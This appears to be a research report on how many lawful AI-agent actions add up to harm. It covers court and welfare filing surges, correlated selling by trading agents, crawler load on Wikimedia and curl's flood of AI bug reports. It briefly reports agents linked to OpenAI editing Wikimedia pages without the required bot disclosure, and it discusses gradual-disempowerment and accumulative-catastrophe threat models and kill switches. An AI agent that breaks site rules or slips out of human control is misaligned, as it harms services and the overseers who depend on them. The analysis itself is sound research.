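Schmitz and colleagues offer a risk matrix of 13 factors for judging how exposed a service is to a surge of requests. Five concern the likelihood of a surge: how capable agents are, how many people can use them, how easily an agent can operate the service's website, how much effort a request used to take, and how much a successful request is worth. The other eight concern the damage a surge would do, and include how efficiently the service works, whether the law dictates how staff must process each request, and whether the budget assumes that many people won't claim.

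Courts and tax offices are probably the most exposed services, because successful requests pay well and the difficulty of making them used to keep people away. For example, someone expecting a small refund may not bother to file a voluntary tax return, but might well let an agent file one. A limit of one return per person per year would at least keep agents from filing several for the same person.

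The matrix is based mostly on theory and earlier surges in demand. Schmitz and colleagues didn't place their 84 cases in it, and nobody has yet tested how well its factors predict flooding, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

### Responses and their cost in access

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, usually with small steps such as guidance on using AI. They added friction in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

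Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht wants to reconsider free access to the social courts. It says claimants who risk nothing bring hopeless and sometimes absurd cases. Other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who can't pay, and the court thinks fees would also make these cases more attractive to lawyers. *Sozialgerichte* (Walsroder Zeitung, November 2026) reported a 47% rise in urgent cases and plans for a fee.

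Whether a fee deters someone depends on how much money they have and how much is at stake, and only loosely on whether they are right. Someone whose income support has just stopped may give up a good claim over a small sum. Legal aid would help, but applying for it is another procedure. American federal courts already charge $405 to file a case, unless a judge waives it, and this didn't prevent the surge there. In many places the law forbids charging for welfare applications.

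Limits per person are fairer than a cap on the total, because everybody keeps some access. They work well against a claimant who files fifty complaints, but they would have done little in the American courts, where Shah and Levy's preliminary analysis suggests that the growth in filings came mostly from new litigants. Even a limit of one complaint each allows a million complaints if a million people file. To control the length of complaints, an office would also need a page limit or a form with short fields.

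An office can enforce a limit per person only if it knows who is filing. Over 100 jurisdictions have some kind of digital identity system, which can also save claimants work by filling in information the government already has. But these systems can make filing harder for people who lack the right documents or struggle with the technology. Cruder checks are becoming less effective, since the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots no longer work reliably.

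Some measures to slow requests can target intermediaries rather than the people they represent. In the Netherlands, a reform of objections to property valuations stopped firms from collecting fees on certain requests they file for other people. Owners can still object for themselves.

Using AI to process requests preserves people's access, at least formally. Hesse's higher social court suggests using it to register cases, shorten long submissions to the essential facts and check citations. But a summary could leave out the detail that would have decided the case. A judge could check each summary against the original, but that would use up much of the time saved. In the United States, interim guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, so the technology has so far mainly helped the people who file.

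Redesigning how courts and public offices handle requests is probably the best way to preserve access without overloading them, but it takes years. The German judges' association proposes an online entry point to the social courts, with human help available, which could catch missing documents and premature applications before they reach a judge. Public offices can also pay some benefits without waiting for an application. It would also help if jobcentres made fewer mistakes in their first decisions, since those mistakes are often why objections succeed.

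### From strain to breakdown

One reason Schmitz and colleagues don't consider the operational risk severe is that added friction contained earlier surges in demand, such as mass comment campaigns. The German figures mostly support this view, but Hesse's social courts could still face a record backlog. They finished 19,851 cases in 2025, and at the pace of early 2026 they would receive about 24,600 a year. If they finished no more than before, their backlog of 26,254 cases would grow by some 4,700 a year and pass its 2019 peak of 36,108 in early 2028. They may have more capacity than the 2025 total suggests, since they finished 25,802 cases in 2019.

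Courts and public services would be more likely to break down where quick remedies are unavailable. American federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. A welfare office that must answer every letter and may not charge a fee has similarly few options.

Requests can also create more requests. Vermont's surge began with delays at the immigration agency, and delays at the court could in turn produce reminders, complaints and appeals. This is currently limited because people get tired of writing letters. An agent that tracks deadlines and replies automatically won't get tired. If both sides use one, a dispute could go through many more rounds with almost no effort from either party, and a judge would have to read all of them. None of the 84 cases shows this happening yet, but it would require only somewhat more autonomy than the chatbots used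 in most of them have.

In benefit systems, money could run out before staff time does. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If AI agents helped nearly every eligible person claim, the budget would be too small even if every payment were correct. Schmitz and colleagues think governments that can't raise the budget are likely to cut the benefit, which would leave existing claimants worse off.

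## Markets moved by AI agents that act alike

The surges in the courts built up over months, and one person's filing rarely gave anyone else a reason to file. In a financial market, each sale tends to lower the price, which can make other people sell, so serious damage can build up within minutes.

### How a selling spiral works

Suppose bad news lowers a share index by 5%. Some investors have standing orders to sell after a fall of that size, to limit their losses. Others bought shares with borrowed money, and when their lenders demand more security, they sell shares to raise it. Leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of the index's daily return, also have to sell. A fund that promises twice the return holds £200 million of shares for every £100 million of its investors' money. After a 5% fall, the shares are worth £190 million and the investors' money is down to £90 million. The fund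 should now hold only £180 million of shares, so it sells £10 million.

These sales push the index down further, which sets off more standing orders and more demands from lenders. Each sale is lawful, and some are nearly compulsory because of the borrowers' contracts with their lenders and the fund's promise to its investors. A manager who held on to falling shares to protect the market at the clients' expense might well breach a duty to them.

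A fall in share prices normally stops when enough buyers see a bargain. Until then, market makers (firms that offer to buy and sell all day and earn the difference between the two prices) buy the shares, but they can hold only a limited number. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) model a market maker that demands a larger discount the more shares it already holds, so a late sale lowers the price more than an early sale of the same size. Real market makers may also stop buying.

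Such spirals can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), from the committee that monitors Britain's financial stability, describes two recent examples. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections, and some hedge funds deepened the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, leveraged funds amplified falls in share prices in the way described above. Neither episode spread far to other markets. AI agents could make such spirals worse if more traders sold at the same moment or sold faster than buyers could arrive.

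### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known fast spiral happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

Share indices were already down about 4% that day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. During another large sale within the previous twelve months, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

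High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program responded to trading volume, so this burst made it sell faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

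At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, because many automated traders had stopped trading when prices moved beyond their own safety limits. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny. The penny prices came from "stub quotes", which met the rule that market makers must always offer a price but gave the market no real support.

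The joint report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In 2015, however, British police acting at the request of the United States arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think many people want to sell. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. American authorities said his orders at times made up at least a fifth of all visible offers to sell E-minis on the day of the crash.

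So the flash crash wasn't purely a case of lawful acts, but it is hard to know how much difference Sarao made. He switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The mutual fund company had also made an earlier sale without causing a crash. Stopping Sarao might have prevented this crash, but the lawful programs could still have reacted the same way on another bad day.

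### A run on a simulated fund

The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that work out for themselves when to sell. In the simulation, each agent owns shares in a mutual fund and decides whether to redeem them for cash. If the fund's investments are in very poor condition, it fails whatever the agents do, and if they are in very good condition, it survives even if everyone redeems. Between these extremes, as in a bank run, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both stable outcomes, so an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

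Some of the agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. All of these agents ended up redeeming, even when the fund was strong enough to make redemption pointless. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

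Suppose staying in the fund pays 10 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 9, while redeeming always pays 4. An agent starts with an estimate of 10 for staying, gives half the weight to the latest result, and always picks the action with the higher estimate. Two failures in a row lower its estimate to 5 and then to 2.5, which is below 4. It then redeems every time, so it never finds out that staying usually pays more. Given long enough, every agent that learns this way will have two failures in a row. Without copying or communicating with each other, they all end up redeeming, which leaves them all worse off. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, by contrast, benefit from acting alike.

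Agents based on large language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, some redeemed and others didn't, although the agents were identical and had the same instructions. Their written reasoning indicated that they held different beliefs about what the others would do. Economic theory allows either choice in that range, and the instructions gave them no basis for choosing. When the researchers gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's condition, the agents' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action. Q-learning agents didn't respond to these private signals.

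Anand and colleagues present private signals as a possible remedy for unpredictability, but more predictable agents aren't always safer. If the signals lead all the agents to redeem, the fund loses more money than it would have if only some had redeemed.

The Q-learning result may be more relevant to markets today, since Anand and colleagues say that reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, is common in algorithmic trading. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of the volume in American shares. However, a trading firm would probably notice if a program had learned to sell regardless of conditions, and wouldn't use it. The risk is greater with a program that behaves sensibly in ordinary markets but has learned too much from a few bad episodes.

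### Whether language models follow the crowd

Herding can mean that traders follow each other or that they react in the same way to the same information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) use experiments to test the first kind.

They repeated a laboratory study that Cipriani and Guarino had published in 2009 with human financial professionals. Traders buy or sell an asset that is worth 50 unless a news event has happened, in which case it is worth either 0 or 100. Informed traders know that the event has happened and can see earlier trades, and each gets a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time. The market maker knows only that events happen 15% of the time, so it raises the price too slowly after a run of purchases. Traders who notice this can sometimes profit by buying along with everyone else,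 even if their own signal points to a value of 0.

The human professionals fully followed their own signals in 51% of decisions and followed the market regardless of their signals in about 6%. Hansen and Lee's simulated traders, which averaged the answers of four language models, followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and never followed the market. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

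The AI traders' independence was partly a mistake. Following the market would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of their decisions, but they never did so in those cases, mostly because they ignored the earlier trades. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, a model that relied only on its bad signal would have valued the asset at 30 and sold it at the going price of 62. If it had also considered the earlier trades, it would have valued the asset at 83. When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable decisions, the models followed the market in 47% of cases, and their average profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95.

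The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones reason better and may not need the guidance, and professional traders will want their agents to make money. When the earlier traders were well informed, following the crowd moves the price towards the right value faster, though Hansen and Lee accept that it still has implications for stability.

The experiment also does not rule out herding of the second kind. Almost every AI trader given the same signal did the same thing. Their trades varied because the laboratory gave them different signals, but in a real market thousands of agents may read the same news report. As with the benefit filings, even a slight correlation between a million agents makes the total of their actions far more variable, and the correlation between trading agents could be strong.

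AI agents could also make the same mistakes. When Hansen and Lee made green the colour for bad news and red for good news, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models would have bought on bad news and sold on good. Models trained on similar text may share many such oddities, which could go unnoticed in a market for a long time.

### Similarity that appears only under stress

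Qiu and Han ask how agents could look different in normal times and still sell together in a crisis. Each of their agents has two layers. One turns raw market data into features, such as a measure of how nervous other traders seem, and the other weights those features to forecast the next return. Two firms might get the first layer from the same AI company and train the second themselves. Qiu and Han show that the typical gap between two agents' forecasts can be no larger than

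C₁ × (difference in weights) + C₂ × (difference in features),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the firms share the same features, the second term disappears, and their forecasts can differ only through the weights. They will also miss the same things, since neither can respond to something that the shared layer leaves out. This is only an upper limit, however. Lowering it doesn't prove that the forecasts actually move closer together, because they may already have been well below it.

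In the model, a calm market could also lead to a violent one. Once an agent has adjusted its position, it holds shares in proportion to forecast return ÷ (risk aversion × variance), up to a borrowing limit. If measured volatility halves during a quiet year, the variance falls to a quarter, and with the same forecast the agent's target rises to four times as many shares. If volatility then returns to its old level, the agent tries to sell three quarters of them, and so does every other agent that measures risk in the same way. Qiu and Han hypothesise that similar features make this joint selling worse.

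If they are right, supervisors can't judge the danger by comparing firms' past trades, because the agents may often have traded differently until the crisis. Supervisors would need to know what the firms' models have in common, and some of this information exists. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey of British financial firms, outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems the firms consider most important, and three suppliers account for 79% of the firms' reported relationships with cloud and computing suppliers.

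Having firms use different models would help, but perhaps less than hoped. At a workshop recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures between firms even when their models differ.

### What trading firms let agents do

Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey in which 80% of respondents use agents to support decisions that people control, 46% have agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all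 kinds of financial work. Fewer than one firm in ten expects agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网. Only about 100 firms completed the survey's full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but the survey supports them for at least the next year.

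The Bank of England has voiced more concern about AI in financial markets over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in those markets, but that herding was a possible risk, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By the following spring, the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* warned that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In June, Breeden said that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall now also thinks trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers.

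In November 2026 the committee still judged that critical parts of the financial system made only limited use of AI agents. But it concluded that "individually intended actions could nevertheless produce destabilising collective outcomes", including when different firms' agents interact. This is very close to the aggregation objection, and it comes from a public authority responsible for the whole system. The committee wants the Bank and other authorities to assess whether system-level safeguards are adequate, because a firm that tests only its own agents could find nothing wrong with them.

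Simulation is one way to look for such outcomes in advance. Project Logos is a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They put agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market and study which features of the agents' design lead to herding. The project could also test remedies, such as giving agents objectives that include the public interest. Its results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms eventually use.

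### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges stop all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Under separate rules, exchanges pause trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average.

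Circuit breakers avoid most of the difficulties that a court would have with a selling spiral. The exchange only has to know the level of the index to halt trading. It doesn't have to identify the sellers, decide whether any of them was careless, or prove that one sale caused another. The halt applies to everyone, so a trading agent can't get around it on that exchange, whatever its instructions.

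At its lowest point in the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index was down about 9.2%, which was short of the 10% fall that was then the lowest threshold for a market-wide trading halt. The five-second pause in futures trading came from a different safeguard. Regulators later lowered the market-wide thresholds and based them on the S&P 500.

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive but can't raise the value of shares. American exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, as investors realised how much the pandemic would damage the economy, and prices kept falling until later that month. A gradual decline may never trigger a halt.

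A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them, and on 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that week. AI agents could anticipate a halt at least as well as those investors, and would probably react faster.

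In 2010, a pause of a few seconds was enough for buyers to return. If most traders use agents with the same model and the same data, a pause may achieve less, because the agents will reach the same conclusion when trading resumes. A fifteen-minute pause does give people time to change the agents' instructions, if they are paying attention and understand what the agents are doing.

Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. European rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their own outstanding orders at once. A market-wide switch aimed only at AI would be harder to use than a circuit breaker, because somebody would have to decide which models were faulty while prices were falling. It could also remove agents that were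 buying and make the fall worse, as the withdrawal of automated traders did in the flash crash.

Circuit breakers work only where there is an exchange that can stop trading. The Financial Policy Committee also worries that consumers' agents could respond to the same information by moving deposits between banks. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and they had to give the instructions themselves. There is no index of withdrawals that could trigger a halt across all banks. According to the Bank of England, some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This could slow a run, but it also stops customers from using an agent to find a better savings rate.

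## Depleted resources and slowly weakened institutions

Some aggregate harms could take years to develop, compared with minutes for a flash crash and months for a court backlog. AI is already depleting shared resources, such as the server capacity of free websites and the spare time of volunteers, and much of this can be measured. Some researchers also expect AI to weaken institutions slowly by taking over work that those institutions need people to do, though their argument is mostly about the future. Either harm could occur without the other. For example, free websites could fail in a country whose government and economy still served people well.

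### Crawlers on free websites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, lets anyone read and copy its articles, images and videos. AI companies collect training data from its sites with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images and videos grew by 50% from January 2024 to the spring of 2025, largely because crawlers were gathering images for AI models.

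A crawler's visit tends to use more of a site's resources than a reader's. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in regional data centres, which use fewer resources to serve them than its core data centres do. When a hundred people in one region read the same article, the first request may have to go to a core data centre, but the regional copy serves the other 99. A crawler that reads a hundred obscure pages once each sends most of its requests to the core. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic to the core, so the average bot view caused about three and a half times as much core traffic as the average human view.

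Crawlers also use up the spare capacity a website needs for surges in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and for about an hour some of its internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say a surge like this shouldn't have caused trouble.

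More recent figures are less detailed. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reports "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) cites data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits by AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year.

Wikimedia may be partly responsible for the problem. An editor of the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out that the Foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so a company that wanted to spare Wikimedia's servers had no better way to get them than crawling. Birgit Mueller replied that crawlers also fetch material available in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website.

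The Wikimedia Foundation now asks each crawler to download media files at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that speed, a crawler can copy about 270 gigabytes a day and would need five years to copy a 500-terabyte collection. The limit hinders volunteers who want to set up an independent copy of the site, which Wikimedia's principles entitle them to do. Yet a thousand crawlers could each obey it and together use 25 gigabits per second.

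### Whether crawling is lawful

Courts have not settled when crawling a public website is lawful. Copyright is less of an obstacle at Wikipedia than at a newspaper, because Wikipedia's licences allow commercial reuse with attribution. The load that crawling puts on servers is a separate legal question. In 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, a website that compared online auctions, to stop crawling eBay. Its crawler made only about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the judge reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could continue, others would follow and eBay's service would suffer. In 2003 California's highest court held that this kind of claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that collecting data from public pages probably doesn't violate the main American law against hacking.

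Some companies have sued over AI crawling, but Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that lawsuits aren't practical for the many open-source projects with the same problem.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation accused agents it linked to OpenAI of making millions of automated requests, as InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports. The Foundation thinks the requests may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its search services in May. The agents had also edited pages without the disclosure and community approval that Wikimedia requires of bots. The episode shows how much load agents can put on a public service, but it isn't a clear case of lawful acts adding up to harm, because the agents broke the site's rules and perhaps the law.

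AI can also weaken a free website by keeping readers away. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports on a University of Washington paper which found that Google's AI summaries cut the number of people who reach Wikipedia through search by about 5%. Google disputes the measurement. Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so fewer visits could eventually mean fewer volunteers, though this is a forecast.

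### Volunteers' attention

A software project can't easily buy more of its volunteers' time, the way a website can buy more servers. The program curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's rewards for reports of security flaws. The project had received seven reports in one 16-hour period, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

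Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour each on every report, seven reports take 21 hours of the team's time, though each sender may have spent only a few minutes with a chatbot.

Inventing a flaw to collect a reward could be fraud. Many senders probably believed what a chatbot told them, which is no offence, but the team had to read their reports just as carefully. Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on rewards, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

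Ending the rewards removed a reason to send reports, whether good or bad. Some people had used AI well, and over a hundred of their reports had helped the project fix real problems, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. As models improve, false reports should become rarer, but this may not save the team any time, because the team can discard a false report after checking it but has to fix a real flaw. The courts have a similar problem with justified claims. Maintainers can also use AI to find flaws before outsiders report them, and Anthropic has offered open-source projects access to one of its models through the Linux Foundation.

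### Electricity

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, including cooling and idle machines but not training. That summer, OpenAI put the number of prompts people sent to ChatGPT at about 2.5 billion a day. If each of them used as much electricity as Google's median prompt, a year's total would be

2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh × 365 ≈ 0.22 terawatt-hours (TWh).

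Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, about 2,200 times as much, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Every person on Earth would have to send almost 700 median prompts a day to use that much. Short chats are therefore a tiny part of the total, which includes ordinary cloud computing, video, AI training and much longer AI tasks.

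Agents could change this, because one task may require hundreds of calls to a model. Suppose a billion people each had an agent that used 240 Wh a day, as much as a thousand median prompts or a 10-watt bulb left on for 24 hours. Together the agents would use about 88 TWh a year, or 18% of what all data centres used in 2025. This is an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable average for the electricity agents use per task.

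Data centres use a small but fast-growing share of the world's electricity. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres took about 1.7% of it. Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* that data centres' consumption rose by 17% that year, and that of AI-focused data centres by 50%, while total electricity demand rose by 3%. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

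Data centre operators, unlike crawler operators, pay for what they use, so they have a reason to economise. But their bills may not cover the harm from carbon emissions or the strain on a local grid, and that strain can be severe where data centres cluster. In Ireland, data centres used about a fifth of all metered electricity in 2023.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Extra servers or power stations can relieve a strained resource, but an economy or government that no longer had much reason to serve people would be much harder to repair. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could reach that state without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in what AI can do.

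Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for work about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even ideas need people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers usually died out. They think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

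AI then takes over these roles one at a time. A company replaces its accountants because its competitors have done so. A government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies' profits, and automates its offices and later its police. All of this can be lawful, and anyone who refuses may fall behind. Workers then have less to gain from a strike, and a government has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which lives on revenue from oil or other resources and can be less responsive to its people because it needs little tax from them.

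Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution cannot be relied on to correct a weakened one, because institutions can also harm each other. Companies that grow rich from automation, for example, can lobby for laws that favour more of it. Fixing one institution can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now rely for it on a state that no longer needs them.

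In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where society goes. In the worse one, they can't get enough resources to meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. It could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked, so their argument is a version of the aggregation objection in which the harm builds slowly.

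The figures on spending and pay are measurements, and rentier states exist. The argument also relies on three predictions: that AI will take over most of these roles, that institutions will then neglect people, and that the neglect will spread.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "accumulative" AI catastrophes from "decisive" ones. The decisive kind is the usual picture of AI risk, in which one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

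In her example, set in 2040, AI has spread false information, eliminated many jobs, destabilised markets and made surveillance routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kulveit and colleagues don't need a trigger like this, since in their account people could lose control while the economy boomed. Kasirzadeh's example also includes many crimes, such as the cyberattack and engineered diseases, so much of the danger would disappear if agents obeyed the law. A version with only lawful acts would need a trigger that wasn't a crime, perhaps a solar storm that damaged power grids after years of lawful automation had left nobody able to run essential services by hand. This seems possible, but Kasirzadeh doesn't work out such a case.

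She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and more than made up the loss the next year.

### Ownership, votes and resistance

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI does all the work, income will go to the owners of capital, who will still be people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages. On this view, the result would be extreme inequality and concentrated power, but some people would remain in charge and have strong reason to stay there. The essay's author guesses that, if AI systems are reliably aligned with their users, the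 disempowerment of everybody is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its property. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example shows only that one group of owners can lose power to another. The ownership reply seems strong against the claim that every human would lose influence, but it offers little reassurance to the majority, who own hardly any capital.

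That majority would still have votes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, and it probably helped that it had been one long before it found the oil. But Norway still needs its workers and taxpayers, and pensioners live among people who expect to retire one day. We can't infer from either example how a government would treat voters if it needed hardly anyone's work.

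Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that Kulveit and colleagues give no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans, and predicts that decentralised AI with many owners will keep power in check. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require collusion, because the harm comes from each firm or state automating to keep up with its competitors. Wide ownership of AI would help more, since ordinary people would have an income that doesn't depend on their work.

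People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that would slow the decline. Organised resistance to new machines has happened before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811–12. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so a "global and permanent" decline would face many different obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest less effective, but people could start protesting long before a government had such forces. Resistance by itself doesn't guarantee a better outcome, though, as the Luddites' revolt had little lasting effect.

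### Evidence so far

There are early signs of both displacement and resistance. Workers' share of American business output was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, according to official statistics, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of the decline came in the 2000s, well before chatbots, so AI can't be the main cause. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. This spending is evidence of a strong incentive to automate, but it doesn't show that people have lost influence. As for resistance, Jedlička lists hunger strikes against AI development and a 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI. Wikimedia has adapted by selling high-volume access to Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, although *Mining the commons* warns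 that such deals come uncomfortably close to fencing off a shared resource.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because it could look like success for years. In one model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising wages wouldn't refute the theory, and falling wages could have other causes. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws, but they don't say what level of either would be dangerous. A more telling test would be whether governments become less responsive to voters as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, but no large country's revenue has shifted far enough for anyone to check.

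## Who counts as the actor when one model runs as many instances

A court can judge many acts together much more easily if one legal person performed them all. If the debt collector from the earlier example files ten thousand small claims, a judge can ask whether filing that many was reasonable. The court would receive just as many claims if ten thousand unconnected creditors each had an agent file one, but each creditor would have done something ordinary.

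The two cases can use identical software and differ only in how many people or companies are behind it, a number the principal can sometimes change. The debt collector could set up ten thousand subsidiaries and have each file one claim. Courts can look past subsidiaries that exist only to dodge a rule, but somebody first has to notice the common owner.

### Why AI agents are hard to count

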